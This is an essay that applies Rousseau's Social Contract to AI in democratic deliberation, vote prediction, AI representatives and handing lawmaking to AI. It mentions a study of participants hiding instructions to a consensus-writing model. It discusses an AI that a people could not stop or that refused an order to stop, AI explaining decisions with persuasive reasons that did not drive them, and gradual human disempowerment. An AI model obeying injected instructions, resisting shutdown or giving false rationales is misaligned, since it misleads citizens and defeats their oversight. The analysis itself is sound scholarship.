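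The machine does not check facts, so its statement can repeat a group's false beliefs. A participant can also manipulate it by hiding an instruction to the model in an opinion. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) simulated such attacks on AI-written consensus statements, using data from a British deliberation. Their success depended on how opinions were divided and on the attacker's rhetoric, and they worked less well on models that reasoned before answering.

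Other critics object to the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation organised around reaching consensus, and Palomo Hernández points out that the choice of what to optimise already depends on a view of what deliberation is for. The machine's designers partly concede the second point in a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They explain that changing the voting rule inside the machine could give minorities more influence, which means that whoever picks the rule decides how much influence minorities have.

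A statement that everyone endorses may also settle very little. All five villagers could agree that the village needs clean water and should share the cost fairly, and still have no rule about who digs the well. Tessler and colleagues accept that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly.

Members also have to read, write and come back for a second round, which limits how many will take part. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform on which AI agents deliberate on people's behalf to save them this effort. If the agents also endorsed the result, their approval would only be another prediction of what those people want.

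### A statement for every large enough group

On a question like abortion, a single statement that everyone accepts would probably be empty. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) therefore looks for a short list of statements that represents the range of opinions in proportion to their support.

Suppose 100 people take part and the list has room for five statements. Each statement is assigned to 20 people, so any 20 people with similar views have a claim to one. The method guarantees that if all the members of such a group would rate some missing statement "excellent" or better, at least one of them has been assigned a statement they rate that highly. The same guarantee holds for every other level of the rating scale. If 60 people share one view and 40 share another, the first group gets three of the five statements and the second gets two.

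The method chooses statements one at a time. It finds one that 20 people would all rate as highly as possible, assigns it to the 20 who like it most, and repeats the process with the other 80. This prevents it from overlooking a group of 20 who would all rate a missing statement "excellent", because at least one of them will receive a statement they rate at least that highly. Until the first of them is assigned a statement, all 20 are still unassigned, so the method can choose the missing one. It would choose a different statement only if 20 people rated that one "excellent" or better, and the first member of the group to receive a statement must be among those 20.

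This argument also shows that the guarantee ensures a good enough statement for at least one member of the group, but not necessarily for all 20.

The proof assumes access to the rating that each person would give every possible statement. In practice, Fish and colleagues had OpenAI's model GPT-4o estimate the ratings from what people had written. On a seven-point scale, its estimates were off by 0.93 points on average. In August 2024 they collected the views of 100 Americans on abortion and produced five statements, three of them clearly in favour of legal abortion, one clearly against it and one in between. They then asked another 100 people to rate the statements and assigned 20 of them to each statement in the way that gave the highest ratings. Of the 100 raters, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

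But when the researchers simply asked GPT-4o to write five representative statements from the same answers, 78 people rated its list just as highly. The researchers also compared the two lists for overlooked groups. The largest group with a complaint against their own list had five members, and the largest with a complaint against the simple list had nine. Both are well below 20, so the elaborate method had only a small advantage in this test. Its guarantee would matter more on a question where the simple list left out a large minority.

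A second paper called *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) shows that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's estimates get worse. If each estimated rating can be off by one point and there are no other errors, a group may end up with statements that its members rate up to two points lower than the one they could have had. No method that relies on such estimates can guarantee a smaller loss.

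The new version also limits the total number of words instead of the number of statements. An opinion held by nine people out of ten gets nine-tenths of the space. Boehmer and colleagues tested the method on three sets of drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. It beat four simpler methods, but GPT-4o also supplied the ratings used to compare them, and none of the people represented saw the results. Boehmer and colleagues say their work should at most inform political decisions, not automate them.

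Rousseau would prefer many factions of equal strength to a few large ones, and the method sorts people into equal blocs. But the list only records what each bloc thinks. If it contained three statements for legal abortion and one against, the citizens would still have to vote on an abortion law.

### Predicting each citizen's vote

Hidalgo's plan to give every citizen a software agent depends on how well software can predict votes. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested this in *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, with 267 volunteers who had used a website during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The site showed them pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro, and asked which they preferred. The volunteers made 8,719 choices.

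The researchers trained six language models on half of the volunteers and had them predict the choices of the other half. The best model was right 77 per cent of the time, and three others about 70 per cent. In most comparisons, the models predicted choices better than simply assuming that left-wing voters always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's.

The models in this test had only a description of each person, with details such as age, sex, education, location and political views. Two people with the same description would get the same prediction, even if they thought differently. Some models also changed their answers when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

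All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and people who had been to college better than those who had not. The researchers trained the models on equal numbers from each group for this comparison, so the larger number of liberal volunteers does not fully explain the difference.

The models were more useful for estimating what the volunteers wanted as a group. The choices of a random 5 per cent of the volunteers accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in how popular the proposals were. When the researchers added predictions for another fifth of the volunteers, the figure rose to about 75 per cent. Errors in predicting individuals' choices matter less in a total if they cancel out.

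*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) deals with simulated electorates, in which a language model predicts how each real voter would choose and researchers add up the predictions. Errors in the individual predictions do not always cancel out. If the model makes the same mistake about many members of a group, for example by predicting too many Democratic votes among them, it gets that group's vote share wrong, even if the total matches the real result.

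Collecting more information about each person may not solve the problem. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested models that had extensive data on individuals as well as their demographic details, and accuracy still differed systematically between groups.

A prediction also depends on what the model is told to predict. In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), a model read a voter's biography and voted yes or no on a policy, once as a delegate who follows the voter's wishes and once as a trustee who considers the voter's long-term interests. The two votes sometimes differed. Whoever writes the model's instructions therefore decides which role it takes, a choice that Burke and his electors argued over for human representatives.

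### How 80 per cent accuracy can give the wrong result

Suppose 1,000 citizens, 700 in the city and 300 in the countryside, will vote on whether to close rural bus routes and spend the money on city buses. A model predicts 800 of the votes correctly, but it was trained mostly on data from city residents, and 160 of its 200 mistakes are about people in the countryside.

| | City | Countryside | Total |
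|---|---|---|---|
| Would really vote yes | 400 | 30 | 430 |
| Would really vote no | 300 | 270 | 570 |
| No voters whom the model counts as yes | 20 | 160 | 180 |
| Yes voters whom the model counts as no | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Predicted yes | 400 | 190 | 590 |
| Predicted no | 300 | 110 | 410 |

In a real vote, the citizens would reject the plan by 570 to 430, but the model predicts that they will approve it by 590 to 410. It correctly predicts the votes of 94% of city residents but only 47% of rural residents, who would lose their buses.

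If the model's 200 mistakes had been spread evenly, with one vote in five wrong on each side, it would have predicted 458 votes for the plan and 542 against. That is a narrower margin than the real result, but the winner is the same. The predicted total is off only by the difference between the number of mistakes in each direction, which is zero in the city and 160 in the countryside.

In the worst case, all 200 mistakes favour the same side and move 20% of the votes. An 80% accurate model can therefore be trusted to identify the winner only if the winning side's true share is more than 70%. At 95% accuracy, the winner needs more than 55%, and many important votes are closer than that.

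The government could discover the mistake by asking 100 people in the countryside how they would vote. The model predicts that about 63 of them support the plan, but only about 10 do. This check works only if somebody thinks to check the countryside separately. The model could be wrong in the same way about a minority that does not match any category in the data, such as people who look after a sick relative, without anyone noticing.

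### Polis in Taiwan

Polis, an online platform for public consultation, avoids much of this problem by having people vote directly on short statements that other participants write about an issue. Participants cannot reply to one another, which fits a literal reading of Rousseau's remark about citizens who do not communicate. The software then groups people who vote alike and identifies the statements that divide or unite the groups.

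Taiwan made the platform famous by using it for national policy, including a 2015 consultation on how to regulate the ride-hailing company Uber. Participants split into supporters and opponents of the company, but both sides wanted some of the same things, such as insurance for passengers. The government drew on these shared demands when it wrote new rules.

One of Polis's measures of consensus multiplies the rates of agreement in the different groups. Suppose one group has 900 people and another has 100. If 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement that 60% of each group agrees with scores 0.36 and ranks higher, even though 83% of all participants support the first statement and only 60% support the second.

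This measure counts groups rather than people, which is what Rousseau objected to about factions. But Polis uses it to find what the factions have in common, and he would approve of that. It is a reasonable way to choose topics for negotiation, but it would be a poor way to pass laws, because a small group could block almost anything and the result depends on how the software draws the groups.

Participation is also voluntary, so those who take part may not resemble the population. In Taiwan, the officials who ran a consultation did not have to adopt its results. By Rousseau's standard, Polis helped the government prepare a proposal, but the people had no vote on the final rules.

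### Takahiro Anno and Team Mirai

Anno calls his approach "broad listening", the reverse of broadcasting. It uses AI to collect messages from many people and arrange them so that a politician can take them in. When he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024, his team used software to group online comments by theme. The team also published his platform on a website for programmers, where anyone could suggest changes, and accepted some of the suggestions.

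He came fifth, with about 155,000 votes, but the following year he won a seat in the upper house of parliament as leader of a new party, Team Mirai. The party won 11 of the 465 seats in the 2026 lower-house election. HuffPost Korea called the result an upset in its interview with Anno that August.

Team Mirai, a party that uses AI, has had more success than candidates who promised to let AI govern. Gudiño and colleagues mention an "AI mayor" who stood in Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, and won 4,013 votes in 2018 but only 516 in 2022. Team Mirai asks people to elect human beings, who can answer for what they do with the comments.

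The tools' effects are less clear. Some suggestions from the public changed Anno's platform, but the fact that his party won seats is not evidence that broad listening made its policies better or more popular. Voters may have liked its other policies, or Anno himself, a 35-year-old engineer who was new to politics.

日本時事新聞's *チームみらいが党の目標「OKR」を公開* (2026) reports that the party has since published its internal targets for October to December 2026. By 30 October, its departments had met 4 of their 77 targets and were on course for another 44. The offices of its 12 members of parliament had set 97 more, which the party had yet to assess. These figures help voters judge how well the party carries out its plans, but they do not measure how often a public comment changed a bill.

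In July 2026 Anno said that AI could transform society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did and would reshape government and policymaking, according to News On Japan's *AI Will Change the Way Countries Are Run, Says Mirai Leader*. His party's present tools only show politicians what people have said, and the politicians decide what to do about it.

### If the predictions were perfect

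A model that could perfectly predict every citizen's vote on any proposal would be very useful to a people that made its own laws. Drafters could drop proposals that were bound to fail and look for versions that more people would accept. Citizens could also use the model to test whether silence meant consent. If it predicted that most of them would reject an order nobody had openly opposed, they would have a good reason to call an assembly.

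The model would still predict answers only to the question it was trained on. The Brazilian volunteers chose the proposal they preferred, so a perfect prediction of their choices would describe the will of all. Researchers could instead ask people what they thought was best for the country and train a model on those answers. That would be closer to what Rousseau wanted, but if people were wrong about the common interest, a perfect model would reproduce their error.

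On the will reading of the general will, even the right answer would not be law until the citizens had voted for it. The experiments add a practical reason for requiring a vote, which is that people change their minds while making a decision. Tessler and colleagues also ran the Habermas Machine with 200 people chosen to reflect the British population, who discussed nine questions over three weeks. The share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 per cent at the start to 51 per cent by the end.

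A perfect model of their votes would have predicted rejection of the change at the start and narrow approval at the end. Somebody would have to choose which prediction to use. That choice could not come from the model, because it depends on how much discussion people ought to have before their opinion counts. An assembly makes the choice when it decides to stop debating and vote, and citizens who think it stopped too soon can ask it to vote again.

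## Handing collective decisions to AI

A people with a model that predicted its votes very well might want to stop voting and let the model decide. Many people would apparently welcome something similar. In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain asked people in several countries whether they would replace some of their politicians with AI. Lechterman reports in *The Perfect Politician* that 51 per cent of Europeans were in favour, as were more than 75 per cent of Chinese respondents, 40 per cent of Americans and 31 per cent of Britons.

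Replacing politicians could mean many things, though. Rousseau's verdict depends on what the people hands over and whether it can take it back.

### From advice to irrevocable power

The table applies the rules of *The Social Contract* to four arrangements. It separates applying an existing law from making a general rule, which Rousseau reserves for the people.

| Arrangement | Applying a law | Making a general rule |
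|---|---|---|
| The AI advises, and people decide | Legitimate | Legitimate if the people votes on the rule |
| The AI decides, but the people can stop it | Legitimate | May pass for the people's will (II.1), but is not yet law (III.15) |
| The people can stop the AI in law but not in practice | No longer a real commission | Usurpation |
| Nobody can ever stop the AI | Void | Void |

Rousseau does not object to the people taking advice, even if they always follow it. A village that asked an AI for a plan every month and voted for every plan would still be making its own laws. If it had approved 200 plans and nobody read them any more, the votes would be weak evidence that the plans were good, but the villagers could still refuse the next one.

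An AI that decides unless the people stop it is in the same position as a human ruler whose commands nobody opposes. Its rules can stand for the time being as long as the people are free to object, but using that freedom takes time. Suppose an AI issues 600 general rules a year, and the citizens meet monthly and can examine five rules at each meeting, or 60 a year. If they would reject 30 of the 600 and they choose which ones to examine at random, they will stop about three and live under the other 27. They would do better if any citizen could call attention to a rule, as in Condorcet's plan. They could also insist on examining every rule before it takes effect, but then the AI could make rules only as fast as they could examine them.

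The third arrangement is the hardest to judge. The people may dismiss the AI whenever they like, but nobody else knows how to run the water, power and payment systems. Rousseau admits in III.18 that changing a government is always dangerous, and advises against it unless the government has become incompatible with the public good. But he calls this "a maxim of policy and not a rule of right". So the danger of dismissing the AI does not by itself take away the people's freedom to do it. At some point, however, the harm would be so great that nobody could choose it, and a vote to keep the AI would then show only that the citizens want these services to continue.

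In III.1 Rousseau describes a government that uses the public force to follow its own will, so that there are "two Sovereigns, one rightful and the other actual". He has a disobedient prince in mind, but a people that could not do without its AI would have the same problem even if the AI had never disobeyed, because the people could do nothing if the AI refused an order to stop. The people could find out how dependent it was by switching the system off for a week, as hospitals test their emergency generators. If the week went badly, the people would at least learn which staff, records and equipment it needed to keep.

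Rousseau is clearest about power that the people can never take back. He writes in II.7 that the people "cannot, even if it wishes, deprive itself of this incommunicable right" to make law. Even if the citizens voted unanimously that nobody may ever repeal the AI's powers, they could still repeal them later. If they built a system that nobody could switch off, their vote to build it would also be void, but they would have no way to take the power back. They would be like Rousseau's private citizens under a usurper, who are forced to obey but have no duty to.

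### An AI built to share the people's aims

Rousseau thought only chance could keep a ruler's will in lasting agreement with the general will (II.1), because nobody can manufacture a good king. But engineers try to give AI systems particular aims, and if they built one that shared the people's aims, its agreement with the people would come from design.

AI weakens Rousseau's premise that a particular will tends to partiality, which is no longer a safe assumption about every possible ruler. A king has relatives, favourites and a treasury to fill, but software need not have any of these. Kim uses this difference to argue that AI could look for the best policy without party loyalty, while conceding that ChatGPT has gender and political biases. An AI may also favour whoever built it. Still, people can look for these faults and sometimes correct them, whereas Rousseau thought that partiality came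 with having a will of one's own.

Designing an AI to agree with the people also weakens Rousseau's claim that nothing could guarantee lasting agreement, though by less than it seems. Suppose the people vote on 300 laws, and an AI that has not seen the results makes the same decision on each one. We could be 95 per cent confident that it would disagree with the people on no more than about one in a hundred similar laws. If it then made 500 such laws a year, the people might have rejected up to five of them. A citizen might well prefer that record to her parliament's.

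But this test compares the AI with votes, so nobody can repeat it once voting has stopped. After twenty years, the laws would cover matters the people had never voted on, and the AI's own laws would have changed what people wanted. A review reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI Has a Democracy Problem* argues more generally that people form their preferences in the process of governing, so a government cannot simply count those preferences.

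The designers also have to decide what the AI should do when the people changes its mind. If they build in the people's current aims, today's citizens will govern those of twenty years from now, which Rousseau calls absurd. If they have the AI ask the people about each new law, the people is voting again. If they have it work out the people's new aims from other evidence, they must choose what counts as evidence and how much change is enough, and those choices will shape every later law.

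Even if they solved all of this, perfect agreement would not refute Rousseau's remaining premise, that a people cannot will today whatever someone else will want tomorrow. That premise does not depend on disagreement. Also, if a people that promises simply to obey dissolves itself, the general will that the AI was built to match no longer exists, even if the AI goes on satisfying millions of individuals. This follows only on the will reading of the general will. If the general will is instead a fact about the citizens' common interest, it would survive the end of voting, and Rousseau would have little ground for objecting to an AI that tracked it perfectly.

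Lechterman tests other defences of democracy against an imagined "algocrat", an AI that has read everything people have ever digitised and rules by its own judgment of justice and the common good. If democracy is valuable only for its results, and the algocrat gets better ones, we would be obliged to hand over power. Other philosophers value democracy because it treats people as equals, but this gives less reason to reject the algocrat, which is not a person and would not live among us enjoying the privileges of rank. The remaining objection is that citizens could not see the laws as their own work and would feel like strangers in the world those laws had made. Lechterman grants that many people might accept this in exchange for much less injustice.

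Rousseau's objection is different because it concerns citizens' duty to obey their laws, not how they feel about them. For him, contented subjects of the algocrat would have no more duty to obey it than miserable ones. The best answer to him comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that someone has authority over us if following his directions, rather than our own judgment, makes us better at doing what we have reason to do. For example, a sailor should follow a pilot through waters that only the pilot knows. By this standard, a sufficiently good AI would have authority whether or not anyone had voted for it.

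Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for ourselves is more important than deciding well, such as whom to marry. Rousseau in effect puts all lawmaking under this exception. That seems to go too far for a law on the purity of drinking water, where most people would just want the right answer. It is more plausible for a law on who pays for the water, because there citizens are deciding what they owe one another.

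### AI candidates and representatives

People have already tried to put AI into elected office. Lechterman mentions Alisa, a chatbot that challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and SAM, which developers in New Zealand built with similar ambitions. In Britain's general election of July 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as AI Steve, a program that residents could talk to at any hour. He proposed to turn their conversations into policies, have a panel of local people approve them, and vote accordingly in Parliament, but he came last with 179 votes.

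That summer, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a ChatGPT-based bot called VIC make all his decisions. He won about 3 per cent of the vote. In September 2025 Path to Rebirth, a small Japanese party that had just failed to win any seats in the upper house, announced that an AI would be its next leader, with Koki Okumura, a doctoral student, as nominal leader.

None of these systems has held the legislative or city office it was meant for, so they show more about how such a representative would fit into the law than about how well it would govern.

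Later theorists first require that a representative be authorised. In Brighton and Cheyenne, the legal candidate was a man, and the voters would have authorised him. Miller's promise to follow his bot in everything resembles the promise that Rousseau says a people cannot make, but Miller was one man standing for an office that carries out laws. Rousseau's citizens may give such a job to anyone they like, including someone who takes all his advice from a program. Endacott wanted to be a lawmaker, so the objection in III.15 applies to him with or without the software. His plan softens the objection because it resembles the instructions that Rousseau recommended for Polish deputies. But Rousseau wanted the assembled voters to approve those instructions, whereas Endacott's plan left approval to a panel.

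The power to dismiss a deputy lets voters replace him and gives him a reason to behave well. Voters can replace an AI too, but it has no career to lose, so the threat of dismissal works only on the people behind it. Those people may include a supplier whom nobody elected. During the Cheyenne campaign, OpenAI shut down the first version of VIC because it broke the company's rules on political use. If Miller had won, the company could have removed the city's real decision-maker at any time, while the voters would have had to wait for the next election.

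AI's clearest advantage is responsiveness. A program can listen to 70,000 constituents, which no member of parliament can do. It can also explain each decision to each of them, as Pitkin requires when a representative goes against people's wishes. But the explanation has to give the real reason for the decision, and a language model can write a persuasive reason for almost any decision, whether or not that reason influenced it.

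Private explanations tailored to each listener also make a decision harder to contest in public. If a human deputy votes to close a hospital, she gives reasons that everyone can hear, and people who dislike them can find one another. An AI deputy might privately explain the same vote to a pensioner by citing waiting times and to a shopkeeper by citing taxes. Each might be satisfied without knowing that the other had heard a different reason.

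A company can change an AI representative without an election or announcement. A human deputy can change her mind too, but an update may give voters a different representative under the same name. Voters would need to authorise either a particular version or a person who is accountable for every version.

Lechterman doubts, on more practical grounds, that a chatbot could do an elected official's work without human supervision. That work includes negotiating compromises, managing staff, sitting on committees and meeting the people affected by a problem. He allows that a more advanced AI agent might do it better than most people, so his doubt is about particular systems rather than AI representation in general.

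The defenders of representation would agree with Rousseau about some of these arrangements, for their own reasons. Madison wanted a would-be tyrant to have to corrupt several separate bodies. If the same AI guided both chambers and the executive, the tyrant would need to corrupt only one system. But Madison saw no need for the people to ratify laws, and several independent AI systems that checked one another under elected officials might have satisfied him. Pitkin would let an AI overrule its constituents' wishes if it had a good explanation, though she came to share Rousseau's view that being well represented is not the same as governing oneself. Lafont would reject any AI whose decisions citizens had to accept blindly, however good those decisions were, but she could accept rules that citizens could later reverse.

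Urbinati is stricter than Rousseau in one respect. If an AI drafted every law and the citizens voted yes or no after little discussion, this would satisfy III.15. Urbinati would still object that the citizens had given up their judgment, even though they expressed their will by voting.

Tallent worries less about AI holding office than about what it does to citizens beforehand. He argues that AI erodes the general will in four ways: it puts public debate in private hands, makes people's practices more individual, weakens both personal and collective will, and creates a risk of technological despotism. The second is in tension with Rousseau, who wanted each citizen to "think only his own thoughts" (II.3). If most private assistants came from a few companies, citizens who each consulted their own would be getting many of their thoughts from the same place, even though they might look like Rousseau's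 ideal.

Tallent proposes education and media coverage to help a general will form, online platforms to let people express it, and public participation in decisions about AI, which he sees as renewing the social contract. The last proposal is closest to Rousseau's view, provided it ends in a binding vote. The Five Star Movement's platform collected comments on draft laws for years, but most of the drafts hardly changed.

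### Losing control without agreeing to it

In the cases so far, the people have decided to give an AI a task. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, point out that governments seldom ask them to decide this. They compare AI in government with the theories of Hobbes and Rousseau; John Locke, who based government on natural rights; John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose without knowing their own place in society; and the libertarian Robert Nozick. Government by AI falls short of each theory for different reasons. Locke infers consent from people's use of what a government provides, as long as they are free to leave, but nobody can easily leave a country's automated tax system. Rousseau holds that citizens should be co-authors of their rules, which is impossible if they do not know what the rules are.

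Chung and Schiff also write that Rousseau rejects tacit consent as insufficient. This is too simple, since II.1 and III.11 accept silence as consent if the people is free to object. Their own remedies come close to meeting this condition. For example, they suggest that a tax authority give citizens time to review and challenge new algorithmic rules before the rules take effect. Rousseau could accept silence during this period as consent, provided a challenge could stop a rule. He would be less impressed by the citizens' assemblies and design workshops they recommend in his name, because only some of the people would take part and the rest would not vote on the result.

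Consent is hardest to find when nobody makes a proposal. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI advances gradually and no AI is hostile. All three serve people partly because they need human participation. A state that depends on its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars has to take some account of what they want. If AI does most of that work, the state can ignore them more safely, even if they can still vote.

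*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss as unintentional, caused by many agents, and not defined by any single event. In its example, AI takes over paid work until people can no longer afford what they need to survive.

The people might never vote on such a change, because it can happen in small steps. Suppose a country has 1,000 kinds of public decision, all made by people, and each year its offices and companies hand AI 5 per cent of those that people still make. They hand over 50 in the first year and fewer in each later year. People still make about 600 of the decisions after ten years, and about 100 after 45 years.

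Rousseau's account of gradual usurpation fits part of this story well. He usually blames ambitious rulers, but in III.4 authority drifts to smaller committees because they work faster, and "power thus naturally comes into their hands" even without ambition. An AI system works faster than any committee, so by this reasoning it would gain authority even if nobody wanted it to.

Rousseau also saw that poverty can make a right worthless. In a note to I.9 he says that under bad governments equality is "only apparent and illusory", and that society benefits people only when all have something and none has too much. Citizens who lived on payments from whoever owned the machines would keep their votes but might be afraid to use them.

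His account of silence in II.1 fits less well, because it concerns silence in response to a ruler's command, and in a gradual loss of control nobody orders the whole change. A careless reader might wrongly conclude that the citizens in the example consented, since they were free to object every year and did not. One hospital buys a system to schedule its appointments, a ministry buys another to answer letters, and a bank stops employing loan officers. The people may have accepted each of these changes, but they never had the chance to accept or oppose the overall change, because nobody proposed it.

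There is not always a usurper, either. In III.10, the State dissolves because its government seizes the sovereign power, but when decisions are handed to AI, the government may be losing control along with everyone else. Rousseau comes closer to this case in III.11, where he compares the legislative power to the heart and the executive to the brain. He says a man can live with a paralysed brain but dies as soon as his heart stops. A heart can stop without anyone attacking it. If the people still met and voted but their laws no longer changed what happened, Rousseau could say that the State had died even though no one had seized the sovereign power.

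Citizens could answer yes to both questions at Rousseau's periodic assembly while the real decisions moved elsewhere. For his remedy to work, they would also have to ask which decisions they no longer made and whether they could take them back.

How likely these scenarios are is uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of them, notes that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people's influence declines. The assumption about progress looks reasonable for now. It is less clear that people would accept the decline, since those who lose their jobs will notice and can still vote. The scenarios are most convincing where the early changes are comfortable and the painful ones come after people have lost the means to resist.

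### Whether the thesis condemns too much

The strongest argument against applying Rousseau's thesis to AI is that it already condemns almost every modern state. Rousseau accepts this, writing in III.15 that "very few nations have any laws" and that once a people allows itself to be represented "it no longer exists". If he is right, the British have already lost their sovereignty to Parliament, and an AI that replaced Parliament would not take any sovereignty from them.

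Sorota draws a milder version of the same conclusion from present-day politics. Citizens vote every few years, and officials, regulators and central bankers decide nearly everything in between. He calls this a "paradigm of deference" and describes AI as "less a sudden usurper than the logical culmination" of it.

This objection is partly correct. Nobody can use III.15 to condemn laws made by AI while approving of laws made by deputies, because under that chapter both are void for the same reason. A defender of parliaments who wants to keep AI out of them needs arguments from Madison, Pitkin, Urbinati or Lafont.

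The objection assumes that Rousseau can only sort states into free and enslaved. He does so on questions of right, but he treats the health of a state as a matter of degree. Constitutions can be more or less robust (III.11), and regular assemblies can "prevent or postpone" usurpation (III.18). Even the English, whom he calls slaves, are free while they elect a parliament. Voters in their position would keep that brief freedom under an AI they could remove at each election, so Rousseau can say they would lose something by accepting one they could never remove.

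Some modern peoples still have sovereignty to lose. Swiss citizens can demand a vote on a law, and in Tuck's view a people keeps its sovereignty if it ratifies its constitution and leaves ordinary laws to an assembly. If Tuck is right, many peoples are still sovereign, and they would lose their sovereignty if they gave an AI the power to change the constitution. This argument relies on a looser standard than Rousseau's in III.15, which requires the people to ratify "every law".

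The Social Contract contains a better reason for treating AI as a special case. In II.6, Rousseau argues that no prince is above the law, because every prince is a member of the State. Deputies are members too, so they pay the taxes they vote for, and their children grow up under the laws they pass. An AI is neither a citizen nor a subject, and the laws it made would not bind it as they bind the people who live under them.

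This matters most if the rulers usurp the people's power. The small State they form (III.10) still governs itself. If a company controlled the AI that had taken over, the company's directors might form such a State. If nobody controlled the AI, no group of people, however small, would make its own laws.
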